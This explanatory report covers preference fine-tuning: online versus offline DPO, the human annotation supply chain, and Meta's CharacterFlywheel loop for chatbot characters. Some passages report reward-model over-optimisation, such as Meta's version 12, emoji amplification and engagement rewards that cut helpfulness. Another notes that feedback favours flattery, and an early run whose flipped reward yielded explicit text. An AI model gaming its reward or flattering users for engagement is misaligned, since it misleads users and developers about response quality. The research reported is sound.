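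On this view, a reward model can learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and online training then looks for a policy that does well under that rule. Offline DPO has to search through all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't the best policy for any simple rule. The two methods would reach the same policy with unlimited data, but developers have limited data, so learning a reward model first helps by narrowing the search.

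If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first asked for two-word summaries, and the online advantage shrank to about one point. They then measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the answer in the same order. A reward model can learn this metric properly only by memorizing the reference summaries, and a model that had memorized them could copy them out. With this metric, an online batch gave no improvement over offline DPO.

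I find the ROUGE-L result more convincing than the two-word one, because the coverage argument would also predict a smaller gap for two-word summaries. They are easier to write, but there are also far fewer of them, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of the possibilities. All of these experiments used one summarisation task and small models. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger online advantage on long conversations and tasks with many steps, but they did not test this.

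### How much comes from the reward model

If a separate reward model learns preferences better than a policy does, developers might be able to use its judgements without generating new responses. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in preference distillation, an offline variant that closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO.

The policy learns from the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels. Suppose the reward model gives A a 70% chance of beating B. DPO can always reduce its loss on the original label by increasing the margin, but the loss on the estimated probability is lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and rises beyond that. At this margin, A would be about 2.9 times as likely as B in the three-response example. The method therefore removes much of the pressure to widen the margin, which can cause displacement, but it still gives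 no information about C.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the reward model with a DPO policy used as a judge, training both from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the DPO policy could memorise the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than chance. This fits the argument of Swamy and colleagues, because a model that can memorise noise has more ways to fit a small dataset without learning the underlying preference.

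The quality of the teacher also mattered. The trained policy was worse when a DPO policy, rather than a separate reward model, supplied the probabilities. With 30% of the labels flipped, distillation from the reward model reached a win rate of 59.6%, about five points above iterative DPO. The softer probabilities seem to have limited the damage from a poor labeller.

Fresh responses may account for the remaining half of the original gap, but the experiment can't establish that because iterative DPO also chose the best and worst of eight responses for each prompt. Its pairs therefore probably had clearer differences than the stored ones. Distillation took 1.55 hours, about 40% less than the iterative run, so it is a quick option for a company that already has a reward model to try before starting another round.

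### When old pairs work well

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the value of fresh responses depends on how likely the starting model is to write the best responses. In one set of experiments, the reward depended only on length. When it favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, sampling from the current policy helped a lot. When it favoured the model's usual length, fresh sampling made little difference. Old data may continue to resemble the policy's responses if the policy needs only a small adjustment, but it won't if the policy has to change a lot.

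Old pairs can also improve a policy more than the quality of their responses would suggest. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Across 11 benchmarks, the result matched Tülu 3, which started from the same base model but relied on much stronger supervisors such as GPT-4o. Imitating weak responses can make a stronger model worse, but learning from the difference between them can still improve it.

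Delta Learning assumes that a larger model's response is better than a smaller model's, so it needs neither the policy's own responses nor a judge. The Allen Institute for AI used it for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Hugging Face used the same two models to build pairs for SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. Developers can create such data once and reuse it for many policies. But the policy learns only from the differences between the large and small Qwen models. The data does not correct mistakes that both Qwen models make, or bad habits that only the policy has.

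The Tülu 3 developers had found that DPO worked better when the data included responses from the model they were training, rather than only other models' responses. That result applies to one particular mixture of data, so it is consistent with Delta Learning, which shows that a different mixture, with a reliable contrast, can do equally well without the policy's own responses. Neither paper compares a one-off dataset with repeated rounds of sampling, so neither measures what happens as the policy moves away from its starting point.

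### Adjusting the training instead of the data

Another way to use old responses is to change how much the policy learns from them. Nguyen and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce and less to pairs that it would not. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

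In the three-response example, the pair of A and B starts with a weight of 1. If C gains probability at the expense of both, the weight drops to 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075, and the pair has almost no influence. If A gains probability from B instead, the weight is still about 0.5. The correction therefore acts as a form of early stopping when probability moves outside the stored pairs. In theory, it reproduces the online DPO objective exactly if the old model could have written everything that the new one writes, but in practice the weights vary so widely that Nguyen and colleagues have to cap them.

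On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with Llama-3.2-3B as the starting model, the correction raised DPO's win rate from 71.1% to 74.0% according to GPT-4. On summarisation with a weak penalty, most of the other offline methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the corrected version did not. But the correction can't provide a judgment on C, because no weight can make up for a response that is missing from the stored pairs.

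In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) obtained a larger effect with two changes to the training procedure. The first is to regularly replace the reference model's weights, as often as every step, with the weights the policy had just before its latest update. The second is to clip the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for each token (a word or part of a word), in most runs to between 0.22 and 4.48. Clipping limits how much tokens outside this range can influence the loss.

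They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, using three losses: DPO, GRPO and KTO. The ordinary online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline ones. With both changes, offline training matched online training for all three losses. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. This agrees with the evidence from *BPO* that a moving reference accounts for part of the benefit usually credited to fresh data. Compared with offline GRPO, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long, while the Humanline version took about twice as long.

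The method gave clearly worse results when Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of the old responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probabilities. The average log-probability per token in that quarter ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 36% to 70%. Developers can calculate this average for a stored dataset before deciding whether to replace it.

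For maths, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and, rather than going fully offline, generated responses every 64 steps instead of every step. They kept the total number of responses the same. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with this delay, but the Humanline version matched fully online training, with both solving 59.3% of the test problems. Updating the reference model at every step made the runs collapse, so they updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

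Liu and colleagues explain their method with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities when they make risky choices. They argue that clipping imitates this distortion and so brings training closer to how people perceive a model's output. But they assume, without testing it, that people perceive text the way earlier experiments found they perceive money. The method may work simply because it keeps each update small and moves the reference point along with the policy.

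### When fresh data is worth its cost

These explanations can all be partly right, but they give different advice about when to collect more data:

| Source of the benefit | Fresh responses are worth the cost when | Old responses may be enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The policy now writes things that the stored pairs leave out | The policy needs only a small change and still finds the stored responses likely |
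| Judging is easier than writing | Answers are long or need many steps, but are fairly easy to judge | Answers are short, or judging them is as hard as writing them |
| A separate reward model | The reward model remains accurate on the policy's new responses | Distilling its probabilities into the policy gives most of the gain |
| A clear contrast within each pair | The policy has faults of its own that other models' responses don't show | A stronger and a weaker model differ in the way that developers want |

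Coverage is the strongest reason to sample again after a policy has changed a lot. But sampling will reveal C only if the policy writes it reasonably often. Developers will almost certainly miss an excellent answer that the policy produces once in a million attempts, unless they deliberately search for unusual responses.

The case for fresh responses is also stronger than the case for fresh human labels. HyPO used new responses without labels, and Swamy and colleagues labelled theirs with a reward model trained on the old pairs. A company could do the same as long as its reward model judges the new responses correctly. But if the reward model overrates C, sampling more often will only produce more pairs in which C wins, making the policy even more likely to produce C. The company then needs someone who can recognise that C is a bad answer, which so far has usually meant paying people to compare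 responses.

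## How do companies collect human preferences between rounds?

Companies usually buy comparisons from a vendor, which recruits the annotators and delivers their labels in batches. Lambert describes the buyer's side of a small example contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks. Comparing responses is only part of the work involved.

### One contract from start to finish

A company buying preference data first has to find a vendor with available annotators. Vendors can organise only so many annotators at a time, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win further orders. Lambert also describes a recurring problem in which vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data.

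Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the annotators. These long documents set priorities and settle awkward cases, such as whether a polite answer with a small error should rank above a blunt answer without one. Outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022, but the document later disappeared. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, provides a copy that he recovered.

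The buyer also has to reserve annotators, and for maths and coding must do so weeks ahead. Vendors schedule their workers much as AI laboratories schedule their processors, so a buyer who realises that a better checkpoint will be ready in a month often can't just postpone the work.

The amount of preference data a company gets for its money depends heavily on who compares the responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", mentions copywriting work from $45 an hour. Figures for annotators' pace are rare, but *Cheems* (2025), a report on Chinese preference data, states that each annotator ranked about 40 sets of three responses in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes. At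 that pace, if two-thirds of a $500,000 contract reached the annotators, it would buy about 37,000 rankings at $45 an hour but only about 4,200 at $400.

The buyer has to keep a checkpoint running while the annotators work. In a long conversation, the annotator writes a message, chooses between two responses and continues from the chosen one, so the model has to answer in real time. Lambert mentions a concern, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, that people who write their own prompts may prefer answers that agree with them. Someone else could compare the responses, but the conversation would then have to wait for that person at every turn.

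The labels arrive weekly. The buyer uses the first weeks mostly for calibration, checking the labels for instructions that annotators have misunderstood and asking the vendor to correct the mistakes. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, they hope to see the new data improve the model. If it doesn't, the contract still continues, and the team spends the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from a checkpoint it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on datasets that were never used in a final model.

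Data can also go stale while it waits for the training pipeline. Suppose a team's code can't handle long conversations until week seven. The team can't train on the first batch during the contract, so it doesn't discover that annotators have been rewarding sheer length, and all six batches have the same fault. Meanwhile, colleagues have improved the checkpoint, and the stored responses no longer resemble its outputs. For this reason, Lambert says the training code, the evaluations and the plans for using the data must be in place before collection starts. Buying example answers for supervised fine-tuning is less rushed, because those answers don't need to come from the current policy.

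The tight schedule can make annotators' work unpredictable. The feature in 凤凰网 follows a copywriter called Katya (a pseudonym), who joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a large vendor. They wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer, and the managers never named the client. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor cancelled it. With her next offer, she was asked to attend an induction 45 minutes after signing the contract, on a Sunday evening. Buyers can start and stop projects quickly with such a workforce, but they lose people who have learned the task. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, notes that annotators became more efficient as they grew familiar with the work.

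### Why the labels come in batches

Annotators could in principle label responses while training continues. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this at OpenAI with GPT-2, an early language model, and annotators from the vendor Scale AI. A run had 2 million training episodes, each with one prompt and one response. Before episode $n$, the system needed to have received this many labels:

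$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, and $N$ is the total for the whole run. Halfway through training, the large bracket equals 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so annotators had to have finished three-quarters of the labels beyond $N_0$. Training paused if they fell behind. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

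Continuous collection helped on summarisation. With 60,000 labels used to train each policy, annotators preferred the online policy to the offline one on TL;DR 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. On news articles, they preferred it 65% of the time. Continuous collection made no difference on simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style.

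Even so, Ziegler and colleagues decided against doing it again, for three reasons. The software had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy all at once, and a bug in any of these broke the whole run. Testing one part at a time was hard, so they often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. And Scale AI struggled to keep quality high at that speed. By the time it identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model.

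Poor annotators were hard to spot because even careful ones disagreed. When picking the best of four TL;DR summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with Scale AI's annotators 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Ziegler and colleagues missed one quality problem until it had shaped the policy. Annotators preferred the online policy's TL;DR summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet 71% of the sentences in those summaries were copied whole from the original post. Annotators had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copying because it was quick, and they blamed the online set-up for their own failure to catch the problem.

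In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

They recommended batches as the middle ground. A company collects comparisons, trains the reward model, freezes it while training the policy against it, and then collects more comparisons from the new policy. The company can take days to check each batch and can fix one part of the system without stopping the others.

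According to a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, companies work in rounds mostly for practical reasons. Vendors deliver data in batches, and a series of short training runs shows whether a project is on track before all the money is spent. The post also predicted that online DPO would take over once companies could automate the process, which was still very manual.

### From weekly updates to six rounds

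Anthropic used a batched loop for an early 52-billion-parameter assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this "iterated online" training, although Anthropic trained a new model in each iteration rather than continuing with the old one. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For about five weeks, Anthropic replaced the models roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons of their responses. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Anthropic ran several versions at once.

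Bai and colleagues then tested whether the newer data helped because it was better or only because there was more of it. They trained two assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the original model's responses. The other used equal parts of that original data, comparisons of the best of several sampled responses, and comparisons from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Unlike most of the academic experiments on fresh responses, this one used human labels throughout, so it comes closer to testing what a company buys in a new round. But the crowdworkers probably got better at labelling during the project, which could explain part of the result.

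Quality control was light. Early in the project, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic selected them for the quality of their writing rather than by checking their choices, and its researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Crowdworkers also pointed out that the version which generated several responses and showed the best was slow, so Anthropic raised their pay for using it.

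Meta worked on a much larger scale for *Llama 2*, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. About a tenth of the data came from the first five weeks and more than half came from the last four, so most labels were for responses from the later models. At the pace reported in *Cheems*, the final batch alone would have taken about 400 people a full working week, even counting each ranking of three responses as three comparisons.

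Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model and collected new comparisons before each one to keep the reward model accurate on the latest responses. Annotators wrote their own prompts, starting with simple ones and moving to harder ones later. For each prompt, they chose between responses from two different versions of the model and recorded how strong their preference was.

As the models improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. A reward model learns very little from such labels. Meta's helpfulness model matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the pairs with a "significantly better" response, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties. Bai and colleagues saw the same trend, as the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the original model's responses to 67% on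 those from the weekly updates. A company therefore gets less information from each comparison in later rounds unless it finds prompts on which the responses still differ.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds and several ways to deal with this problem. Meta made the prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at the model's weaknesses. It discarded pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly or marginally better. Annotators could also edit the preferred response, or tell the model how to improve it, which gave some prompts three ranked responses instead of two.

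In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had collected but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. A reward model can still learn what people like from old comparisons, whereas DPO benefits more from responses that the current policy might write. To guard against preference displacement, Meta also added a term to the DPO loss that keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely.

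Meta also used the reward model to select data for supervised fine-tuning. It generated 10 to 30 new responses to each annotator-written prompt with its best recent model, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Each human comparison thus supplied a training pair, data for training the reward model, and a prompt to reuse. For very long documents, Meta found human annotation largely impractical because the reading was slow and tedious, so it relied mostly on synthetic examples.

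Meta has not disclosed the price of its preference data. Interconnects estimated in 2024, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on this data for the final model. Little is public about the annotators either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, found that Meta had described the tests Llama 2's annotators took, but not how many annotators there were or who they were. It found no further details in Meta's later reports.

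### Human preferences in 2026

The leading open recipes have since largely dropped DPO. In the 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who had just worked with Lambert on Olmo 3, says Olmo 3 still uses DPO while nearly everyone else has moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy then no longer trains directly on the annotators' pairs, so the age of the stored responses matters less, but developers still need new comparisons to update the reward model as the policy changes.

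Lambert says DPO was most useful for fixing minor flaws in models that had learned from other models' answers, as Olmo 3 had. Companies that generate their fine-tuning data with more refined methods have fewer of these flaws to fix. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part. He points to Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model that improved a great deal from a traditional RLHF stage after its other reinforcement learning.

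Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data for closed models still comes from people. Lambert guesses in the podcast that some human comparisons remain but that synthetic data has a much bigger role. His book says that academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. If the laboratories are right, the studies may be missing a benefit of human data that matters for frontier models, but the laboratories don't publish the comparisons that would settle the question. Outsiders can't easily run those comparisons either. According to the book, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences.

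Vendors are growing fast. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers.

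These figures show that AI companies are buying a lot of expert work, but not that they are buying more comparisons. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes demand moving from simple labels to tasks, simulated environments and programs that verify results. Katya's first project, with its written criteria for a good answer, fits this pattern. Once an expert writes such criteria, an AI judge can apply them to any number of responses, whereas a comparison covers only the two responses the annotator saw. Companies still collect direct ratings, though. Katya's next job was to assess users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions.

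Buyers have also become more demanding. 硅星人 reports that Chinese laboratories now calculate the return on their data purchases, test how much a dataset improves a model, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. It also relays unconfirmed accounts of vendors selling synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so buyers may have to check that the human judgements they pay for came from people.

### Which steps need human judgement?

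Checking labels takes judgement, as producing them does. In *Cheems*, two annotators labelled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed their differences, and the hardest cases went to the algorithm developers. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, senior annotators checked samples from every batch for odd rating patterns and signs of fatigue. If annotators discarded too many examples, the team reconsidered the prompts or asked whether the annotators were ready for the task. Other checks were mechanical, such as removing empty responses and pairs whose two responses answered different prompts.

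The table divides a round in the same way. "Logistics" covers work that software or ordinary administration could handle once someone has set the rules.

| Step | What people do now | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vendor | Negotiate price, dates and rights to the data | Logistics, with some commercial judgement |
| Write the instructions | Decide what counts as a better answer | Human judgement |
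| Choose annotators | Test their knowledge, writing and grasp of the instructions | Human judgement |
| Book annotators | Reserve specialists weeks ahead | Logistics |
| Choose checkpoints | Decide which models' responses are worth comparing | Human judgement |
| Host checkpoints | Keep the models running and responding quickly | Logistics |
| Write prompts | Find requests that expose the model's weaknesses | Human judgement |
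| Compare responses | Pick the better one, say by how much, and sometimes edit it | Human judgement |
| Receive and clean a batch | Remove empty, duplicated or mismatched entries | Logistics |
| Review the labels | Settle disputes and look for misunderstandings or fatigue | Human judgement |
| Correct the vendor | Revise the instructions and explain recurring mistakes | Human judgement |
| Prepare training pairs | Drop near-ties and convert ratings into chosen and rejected responses | Logistics |
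| Train | Update the reward model and then the policy | Logistics |
| Approve the new model | Decide whether it is really better and should supply the next round's responses | Human judgement |

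## What does Meta's published production loop show?

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the language models behind its AI characters, the chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's account, published in March 2026, covers 15 versions released between March 2024 and March 2025. The first seven came before or around the public launch in July 2024. After that, Meta released a new version every three to six weeks and tested each one on live users. Software runs most of the process, but human annotators still supply the preferences.

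### One cycle

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the current version | Answers users and blocks unsafe messages | Users chat |
| Filter and sample the traffic | Removes unsafe conversations and identifying details, then selects prompts | Engineers set the rules |
| Static annotation | Presents stored conversations with alternative responses | Annotators choose the better response |
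| Interactive annotation | Generates competing responses at every turn | Annotators hold the conversation, choose, flag broken instructions and edit responses |
| Train the reward model | Learns from the new batch and all earlier ones | Engineers keep the annotation guidelines consistent |
| Rejection sampling | Generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the best | Engineers set the minimum score |
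| Supervised training, then DPO | Trains on the selected responses and a few stored pairs | Engineers tune the mixture and add data on known faults |
| Online reinforcement learning | Generates, scores and learns from new responses | Engineers choose the settings |
| Offline checks | Runs benchmarks, reward models and AI judges | Annotators compare old and new versions, and testers try to provoke unsafe answers |
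| Seven-day A/B test | Assigns users at random and measures their activity | Users chat, and the team reviews the result |

Meta says its filters remove identifying details before annotation. But Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, relays interviews with four contractors who review conversations with Meta's chatbots. They said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other clients. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but that some personalisation projects allow access to certain personal information. The contractors may not have worked on CharacterFlywheel.

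In rejection sampling, the software picks the most suitable of several models for each prompt and keeps that model's best response only if the reward model's score passes a threshold. The pool includes 405-billion-parameter models that Meta trained in parallel but did not deploy, because the 70-billion-parameter models are cheaper to run. The deployed model therefore learns partly from the larger models' responses.

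Meta gives DPO a small role, using it on a limited set of stored pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems, and accepts that the responses are not on-policy. Most of the work on engagement happens in online reinforcement learning, which takes part of a real conversation, generates new versions of the next response, and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. This avoids simulating a user, but the policy gets no direct information about how its response would affect the rest of the conversation.

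The A/B test normally gives the new version to 10% of traffic and compares it with another 10% on the old one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user chats. Engagement depth is average activity over the week among users who were active at all. The two should be read together because attracting light users can lower depth. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts five more users who send two each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.4 messages, although nobody sends fewer than before.

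### The labeller aged within a month

Meta tested four successive reward models on batches of human comparisons from September to December 2024. Accuracy is the share of comparisons where the reward model agreed with the annotators, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Newest training batch | Static chats, that batch | Static chats, next batch | Interactive chats, that batch | Interactive chats, next batch |
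|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.608 | 0.503 |
| 18 October | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.644 | 0.510 |
| 18 November | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | | 0.669 | |

The September reward model's accuracy was between 0.558 and 0.575 on the three later static batches, and between 0.500 and 0.513 on the later interactive ones, which is close to chance. Almost all of the drop came with the first new batch, 25 days later, and accuracy then stayed about the same through December.

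The drop seems too sudden to be a gradual decline. Meta suggests that each batch captures fairly distinct preference patterns. The policy also changed between batches, with version 10 released on 30 September, and users may have brought different requests. New instructions are a less likely cause because Meta kept its annotation guidelines largely the same. A reward model would also usually do somewhat better on a batch it had trained on than on a new one, even if neither the policy nor the users had changed.

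Retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch. On the November static chats, the October reward model scored 0.557 and the November one 0.725. Because Meta kept the old batches in the training data, the newer models stayed accurate on them. The December model scored 0.742 on the September static batch, slightly above the September model. Over the four models, accuracy rose from 0.652 to 0.746 across all the static data and from 0.573 to 0.650 across all the interactive data.

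But each retrained model had much the same trouble with the next batch. The November model did a little better than its predecessors, perhaps because it was trained on more varied data, but it still scored only 0.546 on the next interactive batch. This is a serious problem for a team planning to generate fresh responses and label them with an old reward model, because many of the labels on live conversations would be little better than random.

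Some faults also needed targeted human labels. The characters often replied in English to users who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and added examples of the failure to the supervised and DPO data. On a difficult test set, language mismatches fell from 75% to 1.5%.

### Three annotators for testing, one for training

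Annotators often disagree about which response is more engaging, so Meta tested whether it was worth paying for several opinions on each pair of responses. Three people independently labelled a sample of pairs from user traffic. Meta then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

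The choice made almost no difference. Reward models that score each response separately reached 70.6% to 71.0% accuracy on test pairs with unanimous labels, up from 66.8% before this training. Those that compare the two responses directly reached 72.1% to 72.9%, up from 67.1%. A reward model can average out a lot of disagreement if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

Single labels were less reliable for testing than for training. On test pairs with a single random label, the first kind of reward model scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before training, which made training appear to have achieved almost nothing. A company with a limited budget could therefore buy one label per training pair and save the repeated labels for the test set. Meta warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgements of how engaging a response is.

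### Fresh prompts helped without new labels

Meta tested the value of fresh prompts by training the same checkpoint twice with online reinforcement learning. One run used prompts from conversations with the latest version, and the other used prompts from conversations with earlier ones. In a live test, the run with newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

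Both runs generated new responses, so this gain came on top of whatever fresh responses already contributed. It probably has two sources, which the test can't separate. Recent traffic reflects what users are asking now. Each prompt also includes the chatbot's earlier turns, so older traffic trains the policy to continue conversations in an older version's style.

In another experiment, Meta removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concludes that the policy was copying and amplifying habits from the conversation history, and it now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

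The choice of loss had a smaller measured effect. From the same checkpoint and data, GRPO produced 1.52% more engagement breadth than online DPO, probably because it uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt. Meta gives no margin of error for this test or the one on prompts. In its tests of whole versions, the margins were roughly 1 to 5 percentage points for depth and 0.4 to 2.4 for breadth. If the margins were similar in these two tests, the 10.6% gain in depth is well above the margin of error, but the two gains in breadth are less certain.

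Meta first selected difficult prompts automatically by choosing those whose responses had the lowest average reward. Long conversations tend to get lower scores whatever their quality, so role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have. Meta now generates several responses to each prompt and favours prompts whose scores vary widely. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of responses that all score the same.

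### Version 12

Before release, Meta has the reward model score responses from the new and previous versions to the same prompts. The win rate is how often the new version scores higher. Here are the win rates for the eight versions after launch, with the changes in engagement that followed:

| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
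|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result for engagement depth, which fell slightly (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Meta attributes this to over-optimisation, saying that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses on which the reward model was unreliable. The low win rate on internal traffic, which comes from chats by staff and hired experts, was a warning sign that the improvement did not carry over to other conversations.

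Meta later set a ceiling of 65% for the win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between internal and user traffic as a warning sign. It reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 exceeded the ceiling, at 68.1% on user traffic, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. A second reward model, which compares two responses directly, gave win rates of 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12, so the ceiling narrowly separates them on that measure.

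The gap between the two kinds of traffic is a clearer signal. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one failure is too little evidence to set a reliable threshold for Meta's models, let alone another company's.

Human comparisons could have provided a further check. Before launch, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while win rates estimated by the reward model ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model correctly favored each new version but overestimated the improvement.

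Not all the gains in the table come from preference training. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which Meta says raised breadth by 1.7%, the version's entire gain. In version 10 the model began sending pictures without being asked, and Meta calls this the main cause of that version's improvement.

### Why user signals stayed secondary

Users already give Meta free feedback by continuing a conversation or tapping a thumbs-up. In a small study, Meta trained models to predict both signals. Their scores rose from version 7 to version 12 and generally agreed with the preference reward model about which versions were better. Meta nevertheless decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, because each signal also reflects things other than the quality of the response:

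- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the concrete answer that follows, so the model learns to undervalue questions.
- They tend to tap thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The balance of positive and negative feedback differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the model can predict a reaction by recognising the activity.
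- A user who was already pleased with the previous turn may react well to almost any response.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded such a signal directly. They used the heart reactions that people leave on responses from the Meta AI assistant. Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety.

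The predictor worked very well for comparing finished models. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not trained on it, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions during live tests. Using it as a reward was riskier. When it had a weight of 0.1, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, heart reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At a weight of 0.3, reactions rose by 28%, or about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

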